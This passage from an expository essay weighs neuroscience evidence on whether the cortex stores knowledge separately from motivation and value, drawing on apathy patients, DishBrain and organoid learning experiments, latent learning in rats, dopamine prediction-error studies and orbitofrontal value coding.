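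These patients are the closest thing in medicine to the machine that Hawkins imagines. They have an intact or nearly intact cortex and a lifetime of knowledge, which they can use when someone asks them to, but otherwise they sit still. Their spontaneous thought seems to stop too, so Hawkins's claim that a model is inert on its own may apply to thinking as well as movement.

One complication is that the patients do what they are asked. Most people comply with requests because they want to be helpful or to avoid awkwardness. If the patients had no motivation at all, they should be as inactive when a doctor questions them as they are when alone. Perhaps requests trigger well-practised responses that don't require motivation. Or perhaps the patients still have motives but have lost a mechanism that starts actions.

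The neurologists Levy and Dubois prefer something like the latter explanation. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises their account, in which the basal ganglia normally amplify a signal that helps select thoughts and actions, and pass it to the prefrontal cortex. After the damage, the signal no longer gets through. The patient can still process the emotional side of a situation but has difficulty connecting a reward with the behaviour that would bring it about.

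Some people with other brain injuries show even more clearly that a person can have a goal without pursuing it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients with adynamia, a severe lack of drive, who often know what they want to do and talk about their plans but can't get started. A person in that state has a goal in the ordinary sense, but only part of one under the stricter definition, which requires a goal to select actions. These patients suggest that motivation has at least two components, an aim and the drive to begin, and that a person can lose the drive while the aim survives elsewhere in the brain. Hawkins, by contrast, treats motivation as one thing that the old brain adds to the model.

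### Loss of initiative after frontal damage

Frontal damage often reduces a person's initiative, so the machinery of motivation isn't all below the cortex. According to *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring*, the syndrome that Laplane described can also follow damage to the frontal lobes, close to the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies where the two hemispheres face each other.

The damage in these cases affects the deep white matter, the long fibres that link brain regions. Cutting the fibres between the basal ganglia and the cortex could produce the same symptoms as destroying either region. These cases therefore show that initiative depends on a circuit that runs through the frontal lobes, but not that the cortex generates it. Damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex also reduces purposeful behaviour, but it does so because patients have trouble working out a plan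 and holding it in mind. This is a loss of knowledge or skill, which is consistent with Hawkins's view.

Frontotemporal dementia, in which parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, provides better evidence. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a study that placed patients in a room stocked with their own favourite food, drinks, reading and music. The patients explored less on their own initiative, and their favourite things didn't attract them. They may no longer have valued these things, or they may have valued them but been unable to turn that value into action, like the patients with basal ganglia damage. The paper treats impaired valuation as well established in this disease, and adds that it also appears in humans and other primates with damage confined to the ventromedial frontal cortex. This region is the lower part of the frontal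 lobe's inner surface, and it overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), above the eyes.

So the double dissociation is incomplete. Some basic drives survive without a cortex, and some knowledge survives without the motivation to use it, but damage to one part of the cortex impairs valuation. Hawkins could reply that this part holds a model of what the old brain rewards. "Chocolate will please me" is a fact about the world, at least if the world includes one's own body, and a person who lost that fact would walk past the chocolate. This is a fair reply, but a stored prediction of reward is a value. The reply therefore gives up the claim that knowledge and values are stored separately, and leaves Hawkins with Byrnes's weaker claim that the rewards come from elsewhere.

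### Cortical neurons that play Pong

Cortical neurons can live for months in a dish. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. They named the system DishBrain.

Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position by which of them were active and how fast they pulsed. The neurons' activity in two other areas of the chip moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The cells received no dopamine or other reward. Kagan and colleagues chose this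 feedback because of the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to avoid surprising input.

They compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen. Rallies got longer across 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 sessions with eleven human ones. They didn't get longer on chips without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, or when random noise moved a simulated paddle. The human cultures improved as much as they did partly because they began significantly worse than the chips without cells. By the end, the human cultures had longer average rallies than every control group. On a stricter measure, the number of rallies with more than three hits, they clearly beat only the simulated paddle.

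A further 486 sessions varied the feedback. In one version, a miss led to silence instead of noise, after which the ball restarted at random. In another, a miss led to no feedback, and the ball bounced and carried on. Only the cultures that got the original feedback improved over time, though those that got silence still did better than those that got no feedback. Kagan and colleagues concluded that information alone isn't enough, and that "there must be a motivation" for learning to influence what the neurons sense.

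They also offered an explanation that doesn't mention motivation. Rapid, regular pulses are known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit might preserve the wiring that produced the hit. The noise after a miss might disrupt the wiring that produced the miss. On this account, the stimulation changes the wiring directly, without the neurons avoiding anything.

One measurement by Kagan and colleagues is a problem for the idea that the neurons acted to reduce surprise. As a rough measure of surprise, they calculated how disordered the cells' activity was before and after feedback. It became more disordered after the noise, as they had predicted, but even more so after the silence, although the cells learned less from it. They acknowledge that disorder inside the culture doesn't simply reflect disorder in its input, and they describe their results as supportive but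 not conclusive.

### The dispute over what the neurons did

The word "sentience" in the title caused a dispute. Thirty neuroscientists signed a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. They considered the paper's use of such terms unsupported and said it oversold the work. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the words in a technical and deliberately modest sense. In their literature, "surprise" is a quantity from information theory, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentience" means responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that they had left out some of the earlier work the critics cited, and proposed that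 papers in the field include glossaries.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the authors' honesty, but it weakens the result as evidence about motivation. If "sentience" means only adaptive responsiveness, "goal-directed" may mean only that performance improved on a task that somebody else set. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the experiment but said its results were no surprise, because this is how networks of neurons adapt to input. She described the dishes' output as simple circuit responses.

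In a later control, described in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong et al. (2024) connected a non-living gel to a simulated game of Pong, and the gel also got better at playing. The researchers told Physics World that charged particles in the gel move in a way that stores a memory of the ball's path over the whole game. Popular Science's *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong* puts the gain in accuracy at about 10% at most, and the gel took 20 minutes to reach its peak. Nobody thinks the gel wanted to hit the ball, so better play can't by itself be a sign of wanting.

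### Organoids and an artificial coach

The most careful work since then uses brain organoids, small lumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The task was to keep the pole upright by moving the cart. Pulses to two neurons represented the pole's angle, and the firing of two others pushed the cart left or right. An attempt ended when the pole tilted by more than 16 degrees.

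The software gave training signals only between attempts, and only when average performance over the last five attempts had fallen below the average over the last twenty. It did this by stimulating neurons that had no direct role in sensing the pole or moving the cart. Under random training, it picked five of these neurons by chance. Under adaptive training, a reinforcement learning algorithm picked a pair, favouring pairs whose stimulation had led to improvement before. A third condition had no training signal.

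Robbins and colleagues tested 16 organoids over more than 125 hours, mostly in 15-minute cycles separated by 45 minutes of rest. They counted a cycle as proficient if the organoid's better attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold they took from the top 1% of results for a random controller.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
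| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), the university's account of the *Cell Reports* version, reports 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. In the earlier figures, a number as high as 46% comes only from experiments that used adaptive training throughout. Comparing 22.8% with 4.4% is fairer, because those figures come from experiments that alternated between the conditions. That comparison is still imperfect, because the random signals went to five neurons and the adaptive signals to two. But a fivefold difference is large enough that some real training effect seems very likely.

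The effect didn't last. After 45 minutes of rest, the organoids' performance had returned to its starting level, and the DishBrain cultures also seemed to start learning over in each session. David Haussler, one of the organoid researchers, suspects that lasting improvement will need organoids that include several of the brain regions involved in animal learning. If he is right, cortical tissue may depend on the rest of the brain for retaining what it learns as well as for motivation. It is too early to say, because these organoids are smaller than a peppercorn and resemble a brain at an early stage of development.

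### Is the feedback a drive?

In the organoid experiment, the motivation is in the software rather than the tissue. The software measures how long the pole stays up, determines when performance is too low, and stores an estimate of how valuable each pair of neurons is as a target. Robbins and colleagues could presumably train an organoid to drop the pole as fast as possible by changing the score in the program. Keith Hengen, a biologist who wasn't involved, told UC Santa Cruz that the circuits have "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue", but can still adapt. This is close to Hawkins's picture, in which the cortex learns whatever something else gives it a reason to learn.

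The organoid learned a policy, though, which was to push the cart in a suitable direction for each angle of the pole. Robbins and colleagues found that the firing of well-trained organoids settled into patterns that reflect the pole's dynamics. This hints at something more like a model, but a good controller's activity would follow the pole's movements even without one, because it responds to them. The experiment shows that cortical tissue can learn a skill from outside signals, but not whether it can predict what the pole will do.

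DishBrain is harder to judge because the experimenters fixed one rule for the training signals in advance instead of having an algorithm choose them. If cortical neurons have a built-in tendency to avoid unpredictable input, the experimenters didn't supply the drive. They only used it by making bad play produce unpredictable input, much as an animal trainer uses an animal's existing hunger. This would be a very small drive, but Hawkins says cortical tissue has none.

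The organoid results suggest that feedback might improve performance even if the tissue has no preferences. Random signals worked slightly better than no signals, even though they contained no information about what to change. They only disturbed the tissue when it was doing badly. If someone shakes a box of loose parts whenever they are badly arranged and otherwise leaves it alone, the parts will spend most of their time in good arrangements, even though only the person shaking the box has a preference. Noise after a miss in DishBrain could work in the same way.

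Experimenters could help separate these explanations by making hits and misses differ only in the regularity of the pulses that follow. In DishBrain, the signals also differed in speed and length, and only a miss sent the ball off in a new direction. If the cultures still learned without those other differences, an aversion to unpredictability would become more plausible, although irregular pulses might also be better at disrupting the cultures' existing patterns of activity. A version of the blocked-arm test, in which the culture's usual way of avoiding the noise stopped working, would be more convincing. *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that human neurons can now play the shooter *Doom*, though not very well, but playing a harder game doesn't settle where the drive comes from.

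The cultures that got no feedback may still have learned something. Kagan and colleagues inferred that they hadn't, because their rallies didn't improve. But rally length only measures what the paddle does, and a culture could have picked up regularities in the ball's movement without this affecting the paddle, since nothing ever connected the two. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* also reports passing Braille patterns through organoids without feedback, but presents this as a study of encoding, not a test of learning. To find out whether neurons learn about the world when nothing depends on it, an experimenter has to let them learn first and then give them a reason to use the knowledge, as Robinson and colleagues did with their mice.

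## Behavioural experiments: learning about the world without reward

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether animals can build a world model without value signals by letting rats learn something first and giving them a reason to use it later. These experiments began in a dispute about whether animals learn anything without reward. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the dominant theories of the early twentieth century held that a rat in a maze learns connections between stimuli and responses. Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull, two leading theorists, thought that a connection formed only if something rewarding accompanied or followed the response. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what leads to what, and that reward mainly affects whether they show what they have learned.

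### Mazes with no food in them

In 1929, H. C. Blodgett let hungry rats explore a maze with an empty box at the end, while other rats found food in theirs. On the seventh day, the unrewarded rats were still entering almost as many blind alleys as on the first. When Blodgett then put food in their box, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had found food all along (recounted in Croake, 1963, *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats*).

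Tolman and Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with one trial a day. One group of rats always found food, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. According to the caption to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had always found food, and continued to do so. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the knowledge stays hidden until the animal has a use for it.

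On day 11 the rats in the third group didn't know about the food until they reached it, so day 12 was the first run the food could have influenced. If rats need food to learn a route, the third group had one rewarded trip to learn what the first group had practised for eleven days.

The maze robot shows why this is hard to explain without a map. Suppose its maze has fourteen junctions in a row. The simplest model-free learner updates the value of each turn from the value of the place it leads to. After the first meal, only the last turn gains any value. After the second, the turn before it does too, and the food doesn't affect the first turn until the fourteenth meal. Faster versions credit every turn on the trip, including the wrong ones. A robot with a map marks where the food is and recalculates the values of all fourteen turns at once, which looks much more like what the rats did.

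Two attempts to repeat Blodgett's result failed. Croake suggests they failed because the experimenters used dry pellets instead of Blodgett's wet mash, and because one of them used rats that had already been in another maze experiment. Both explanations came after the fact, but considerably more repetitions succeeded than failed.

### Was exploring its own reward?

The unfed rats may have been rewarded by something other than food, such as exploring or being picked up at the end. Experimenters tried to control for this in several ways. Haney let rats live in a maze for four nights, while a control group spent its nights in a runway without blind alleys. When both groups later ran the maze for food, the first group began with half as many errors. Buxton took his rats out of the maze at varying points, so that being picked up wouldn't make the goal box attractive. He then gave each hungry rat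 a few bites of food in the goal box and put it at the entrance. The rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the goal box.

Seward went further by making sure his rats had never run to food in the maze. They explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth he carried each rat to one of the two end boxes, let it eat a little, and put it back at the start. Almost all went to the box where they had eaten, while rats that hadn't explored did no better than chance. No reward had ever followed the turn towards that box, so reward couldn't have strengthened it. Strain did something similar with electric shocks, which he gave in a detached copy of one end of an alley. When he put the rats back in the real alley, 53 of 80 moved away from the end where they would have expected a shock.

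The knowledge in these experiments was rather fragile. The performance of Seward's rats fell to chance when he removed either the differences between the end boxes or the view of the room. Handling may also explain some of the apparent benefit of exploration. Karn and Porter compared rats that had explored a maze with rats that had only been handled, or handled and confined in a box. The explorers did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

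None of these controls removes curiosity. An experimenter can take away the food, but a rat with no inclination to explore wouldn't learn much about a maze. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks and lists errors that persist in them, including the claims that latent learning proves unequivocally that animals can learn without reinforcement and that behaviourist theories can't explain the results.

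Jensen's caution is fair, but the objection weakens the separate-learning claim less than it might seem to. Even if curiosity did reward the rats, they learned the maze under one motive and used what they had learned under another, so their knowledge wasn't tied to the reward that accompanied it. Curiosity may also have only determined where the rats went, and therefore which parts of the maze they could learn. Latent learning can't show, however, that an animal with no motives would learn. Blodgett's rats were hungry and thirsty the whole time. An earlier experimenter, Szymanski, used rats that had just eaten. They didn't get any faster or more accurate until he made them hungry, when they ran the maze efficiently. But his maze led to their home cage, which may have been a reward in itself.

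### Pairing cues that mean nothing

Sensory preconditioning is a cleaner test because the animal doesn't have to go anywhere. An experimenter repeatedly plays a tone and then turns on a light, with no reward. Later the light comes before food, and the rat learns to check the food cup when it sees the light. Finally the experimenter plays the tone alone. If the rat checks the cup, it must have learned that the tone goes with the light, because the tone has never come before food.

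*Preconditioned cues have no value* explains why researchers use this design to isolate a world model. While the rat learns the link between tone and light, its behaviour doesn't change, and there is no reward to give the tone value. Any value has to come later, through the light. The rat might infer during the test that the tone leads to the light and the light to food. Or the light might have reminded it of the tone during the feeding stage, so that it connected the tone with food then. Either way, the rat had to learn the link between tone and light without food.

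The design also addresses most of the curiosity objection. The experimenter determines what the rat experiences, so curiosity can't lead it to seek out informative events. The rat may still find a new sound interesting, but that interest has nothing to do with food. The result also doesn't depend on the later event being pleasant. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (2021), Roughley, Marcus and Killcross used a mild shock instead of food, and their rats came to fear the earlier cue as well as the one that preceded the shock.

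### Dopamine bursts when there is no reward

By the brain's reward signal, most neuroscientists mean the dopamine prediction error. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* sets out the standard theory, in which animals learn from a cue that comes just before a reward only if the reward is unexpected. If animals can learn neutral facts without reward, this signal should play no part in that learning. But dopamine neurons respond during sensory preconditioning, which Gershman (2017) calls a puzzle for the theory because the error in predicting reward should be zero.

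In 2017, a team based at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested whether dopamine bursts can teach rats a link between neutral events. The researchers first needed a situation in which rats normally fail to learn such a link. They paired cue A with cue X until the rats learned to expect X after A, then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Rats usually learn little about C in this arrangement because they already expect X after A. This effect, called blocking, was well known for rewards, and the team found that it also happens without reward.

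The researchers had altered the dopamine neurons of 18 rats so that light from an implanted fibre would make the neurons fire. They switched on the light for two seconds just as X began. Later they paired X with sugar pellets and tested the rats with C alone. The rats searched the food cup more at C than at a comparison cue, D, which had the same training except that the burst of firing came two to three minutes after X ended. In 19 control rats whose neurons didn't respond to the light, C and D produced the same amount of searching. The artificial burst had therefore led the rats to learn that X followed C, which they would not have learned otherwise.

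The searching could still have reflected general excitement at C rather than knowledge. The team checked this with a devaluation test, which measures whether behaviour changes when a reward becomes less wanted. Five of the rats became ill just after eating the pellets, and five others got the pellets about six hours after becoming ill. The first five later searched less at C. So C seemed to make the rats expect those particular pellets, although no pellets had been present when the burst occurred.

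A second experiment showed that natural dopamine activity contributes too. The team silenced the dopamine neurons of 17 rats for two and a half seconds, as one neutral cue ended and the next began. The rats later responded less to the first cue of that pair than to the first cue of another pair, which had been presented without silencing the neurons.

These experiments are ingenious, but their statistical support is modest. The p-values for the crucial differences were 0.049 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second, against the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the devaluation test had only ten rats. The artificial burst also lasted longer than natural ones usually do. Roughley and colleagues provide some independent support. They gave rats drugs that block one of two types of dopamine receptor before pairing neutral cues, and either drug weakened the learning. However, a less selective drug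 that blocks both types had no effect, which is hard for any simple account to explain.

### Same value, different flavour

Recordings show that dopamine neurons respond to surprises that aren't about value. In *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017) gave rats flavoured milk and sometimes changed the flavour to one they liked just as much. Dopamine neurons fired in response to the change. If they signalled only value, they should not have, since the rats got neither more nor less than they expected. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that these neurons signal more than errors about value, even though their firing sometimes fits the standard theory.

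Something similar happens in people. For *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* (2018), Howard and Kahnt scanned volunteers who expected one food odour and got another of equal value. Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, rose at the switch. The size of this rise was related to how much the expectations measured in the volunteers' orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) then changed. Brain scans can't separate the activity of dopamine neurons from that of their neighbours, so this is weaker evidence about dopamine than the rat recordings.

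To correct its map, a learner needs to know what was wrong, not just that something was. A single number, such as "better than expected by 3", can't convey this. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, reported that the pattern of firing across a group of dopamine neurons carries this information. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, from December 2024, finds that the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus shape these responses in different ways. Both are learning regions in Byrnes's division, so the midbrain seems to get some of its information about errors from the structures it helps to train.

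The world model also affects dopamine in another way. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how, after sensory preconditioning, dopamine neurons respond to the cue that has never come before reward. This cue predicts reward only through its link with the other cue, so the value that dopamine signals can be one that the brain has inferred from its world model.

### Does motivation teach the map?

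These findings could mean that the brain uses its reward signal to learn facts, so that world modeling depends on motivation and a brain without rewards would learn facts badly or not at all. They could also mean that dopamine signals many kinds of surprise and isn't purely motivational, and that neuroscientists took it for a reward signal because they mostly studied it with rewards. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2018), the drug institute's summary of its own research, favours the second reading and describes value errors as a special case of a more general error signal.

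The best evidence for choosing between them comes from *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, which describes two tests of whether a dopamine burst makes a cue valuable. Animals will normally work to switch on a cue that has gained value of its own. When a burst had helped rats learn what a cue predicted, they searched the food cup more when that cue came on, but the burst didn't make them work to switch the cue on.

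The other test relies on the fact that, in sensory preconditioning, rats respond more to the first cue after several pairings but less again after many more. The researchers saw this decline when they gave 48 pairings instead of the usual 12. If bursts add value, adding many of them should make rats respond more. If bursts speed up learning about the cues, the decline should come after fewer pairings, and it did. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine simply makes cues attractive, because more dopamine led to less searching for food.

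The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, but it doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from motivation. Howard and Kahnt found that midbrain responses to errors about identity and errors about value were correlated, which suggests the two have a common source. The artificial bursts in the 2017 experiment were also modelled on natural responses to reward, and they led the rats to learn a neutral fact. A real meal might likewise lead an animal to learn about whatever else is happening at the time. If so, an animal's map would be most detailed around the things it wants, even though it doesn't need rewards to make one.

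It is less clear how much the map depends on dopamine. The dopamine-deficient mice learned where food was after a dose of caffeine, which suggests that an animal can do some of this learning without dopamine. The learning does seem to require surprise, since the rats learned little from an event that was already predicted. Surprise differs from reward because a system can measure how far its predictions missed without preferring any outcome, so these results are compatible in principle with learning that is separate from motivation. They fit Hawkins's anatomy less well. The dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, which he assigns to the old brain, so his new brain may rely on the old one for learning as well as motivation.

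### A new hunger and an old cue

An animal that has learned about the world still has to use that knowledge to serve its drives. In the maze example, changing the reward table and recalculating was enough to send the robot the other way. Salt is useful for testing whether animals can change their behaviour in the same way. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty. Experimenters can therefore give an adult rat a drive it has never felt before.

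Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats that a metal lever sliding out of the wall, together with a sound, came before an unpleasant squirt of salt water in the mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall, but they approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

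One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They hadn't yet tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. The control lever still didn't interest them, and they were no keener on the sugar lever than before. When their sodium had returned to normal several days later, much of their old dislike came back, again without their tasting the very salty water again.

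Other animals may do something similar in the wild. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that chew salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain when they need salt.

To describe the change in the rats, Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the pull of a cue at a given moment is

Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV′

Here r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, κ (kappa) represents the animal's present bodily state, and γV′ is the discounted value of whatever comes later. In the bodily state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the learned value is unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −3 and nothing comes later. If salt hunger raises κ to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5, and the lever's value immediately rises to about +2.

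The formula doesn't show that κ has to apply to saltiness alone. If κ amplified the value of every cue, the sugar and control levers would have become more attractive too. The rat also has to know which lever means salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the change requires a memory of the sensation that the lever predicts. So the rats had stored "this lever means salty" in a form that they could use separately from "this lever is nasty". This is good evidence that knowledge and value can be separated, and it is about as close as an animal experiment gets to swapping the robot's reward table.

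The brain mechanism is less certain. A chemical marker of recent activity rose most in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine. It also rose in the OFC, but not by a statistically reliable amount. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change rats' appetite for salt. That experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine there might still affect how attractive a cue is.

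### When the animal has to taste it first

Rats that are short of sodium for the first time often fail a test that looks easier. In earlier experiments, notably by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, rats had learned that a certain action brings salt, but they did not perform it more when their bodies needed salt until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge these results.

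Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call what the taste provides *incentive learning*. An animal learns how good something is in a given state by experiencing it in that state, and its choices don't reflect the new value until it has. They found the same pattern when they made a reward worse. They trained rats to work for sugar, then paired the sugar with illness. Rats that had tasted the sugar again since the illness worked less for it in a later test without sugar. Rats that hadn't tasted it again did not cut back, even though they had all the facts they needed to do so.

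The robot's choices changed as soon as its reward table did, but a rat's choices seem to depend on a stored estimate of what each outcome is worth, and this estimate can be out of date. A drive changes how salt tastes, and the taste then changes the estimate. Adding a drive to a world model therefore doesn't seem to be enough for deliberate action, because the animal must also learn what is worth having.

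The salt lever worked at once because it was a cue that the rats associated with a reward. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that states like hunger and thirst affect action both through such cues and through incentive learning. As Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain, a cue of this kind draws out a response directly, whatever effect the response has. Robinson and Berridge's rats gnawed a lever although gnawing it had never produced anything. They wanted something, but they weren't choosing an action for its result, so they didn't have a goal in the strict sense. An action performed to get salt does involve a goal, and rats often need the extra experience before they can act in this way.

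The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. In some older experiments, salt-hungry rats pressed more on a lever they associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that such a lever can be a cue as well as a tool, which would let the drive act on it directly. The psychologist Robert Rescorla also found evidence in the 1990s that rats sometimes adjust their choices to a devalued reward without tasting it again. Re-tasting may therefore not be strictly necessary, but the many cases where it made the difference still need explaining. The most likely explanation is that the brain stores learned values for outcomes separately from both the drive and the facts. The OFC is one candidate location, since damage there can stop animals from adjusting to a devalued reward.

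## Recordings and interventions: value and goals inside the cortex

Rats that have to taste salt before they will work for it seem to store an estimate of what each outcome is worth, separately from the facts and from the drive. If the cortex holds those estimates, Hawkins is wrong to describe it as a map without values. Neuroscientists have looked for such estimates by recording from cortical neurons while animals make choices. Since a value signal in the cortex might come from elsewhere, they have also stimulated, silenced and damaged parts of the cortex to see whether the animals' choices change.

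### Putting a price on juice

According to WashU Medicine, economists including Daniel Bernoulli and Adam Smith suggested in the 18th century that people choose by working out what each offer is worth to them. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School reported neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) whose firing varied with such values.

Their monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) used a later version of the task, in which coloured squares appear on a screen. The colour of the squares indicates the juice, and their number indicates the amount. The monkey chooses by looking at one of two targets and then receives the juice.

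Nobody can ask a monkey how much it likes a juice, so the experimenters infer this from its choices. Suppose a monkey prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal. The experimenters offer more and more B until the monkey chooses each juice half the time. If this happens at three drops of B to one of A, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. In practice, they fit a curve to hundreds of choices. Without its term for the order of the offers, the curve is:

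P(choose B) = Φ(c + s log(b / a))

Here a and b are the amounts of juices A and B, and Φ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The monkey is indifferent when b / a equals exp(−c / s), and this ratio is the relative value. The steepness, s, measures how consistent the monkey is. For example, a hypothetical monkey with a relative value of 3 and a steepness of 4 would choose B 5% of the time when the ratio is 2 to 1, and 87% of the time when it is 4 to 1. If the steepness fell to 2, these figures would become 21% and 72%, because the monkey would choose less consistently while valuing the juices as before.

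With the relative value in hand, the experimenters can check which neurons follow it. They found three groups in the OFC. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen juice cells follow which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells follow how much the picked offer is worth. For the same invented monkey, with one drop of B as the unit of value, the cells would follow these quantities:

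| Offer | Value of A offer | Value of B offer | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 5 of B | 3 | 5 | B | 5 |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |

The chosen value cells are the most striking because they put different juices on one scale. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers researchers find neurons that encode the value of different goods* (2006) explains that a common scale makes it possible to compare apples with oranges. The signals aren't movement instructions either. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that the responses of 786 OFC neurons recorded in two monkeys typically didn't depend on where the offers appeared on the screen.

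A follow-up experiment found that some of these neurons respond the same way to an offer whatever the alternative is. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) links this to a basic requirement of rational choice, that someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon should prefer lobster to salmon. If each dish has one fixed value, preferences based on those values can't be circular.

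*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review by the philosopher David Barack (2025), describes an older finding that OFC neurons respond to odours that predict particular juices, and respond less to an odour after the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice. The odour still predicts the same juice, but the animal wants the juice less. This makes it hard to defend a value-free cortex by saying that these neurons only register facts, such as which juice is coming and how much of it.

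### Destinations in frontal cortex

Besides values, researchers have recorded signals in frontal cortex that look like goals. In 2021, Basu and colleagues reported OFC neurons in rats that indicated the rat's destination throughout its journey to a reward. The signal appeared before the rat set off, and it indicated the wrong place when the rat was about to go there. Briefly disturbing the neurons at the start of a journey led to navigational errors.

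El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) trained mice on many tasks that required visiting a sequence of goal locations. The locations differed from task to task, but the structure of the sequence stayed the same. Most of the neurons they recorded in the medial frontal cortex tracked the mouse's progress towards its next goal. On the first trial of a new task, the mice could use what they had learned about the structure.

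The neural activity in Basu's rats comes close to meeting the strict definition of a goal, because it represented a destination and the rats' route depended on it. Hawkins's map has no equivalent, so a satnav with a destination entered might be a better comparison. But someone has to enter a satnav's destination, and the rats were heading for those places because they had found rewards there. The recordings therefore show that there are goals in the cortex, but not that they originate there.

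### Reward signals all over the brain

The OFC is one small region, and researchers chose to study it because they expected to find value there. A more recent project recorded from as much of the mouse brain as possible. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. All the mice did the same task, developed by the International Brain Laboratory. On each trial, an image appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the image towards the middle. It got a drop of water if it succeeded, or a burst of noise and a two-second wait if it turned the wheel the wrong way.

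The project recorded 621,733 units, but many of these combine the activity of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated single neurons. When Meshulam and colleagues held the other variables constant, only about 0.5% of neurons responded to the side the image was on, and about 4% to the direction the mouse was about to turn the wheel. Responses to the outcome were much more widespread. Using activity from the first fifth of a second after the outcome, a statistical model could classify the mouse's choice as right or wrong in nearly every region they recorded, with almost perfect accuracy in many.

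Meshulam and colleagues think this result, which spans practically the whole cortex, probably reflects movement more than reward in any abstract sense. A mouse that gets water licks it up, and a mouse that gets noise doesn't. During rewards, activity in many areas rose and fell together about ten times a second, in step with the licking. Hearing explains some of the rest, since a correct turn produced a click from the water valve and a wrong one produced the noise.

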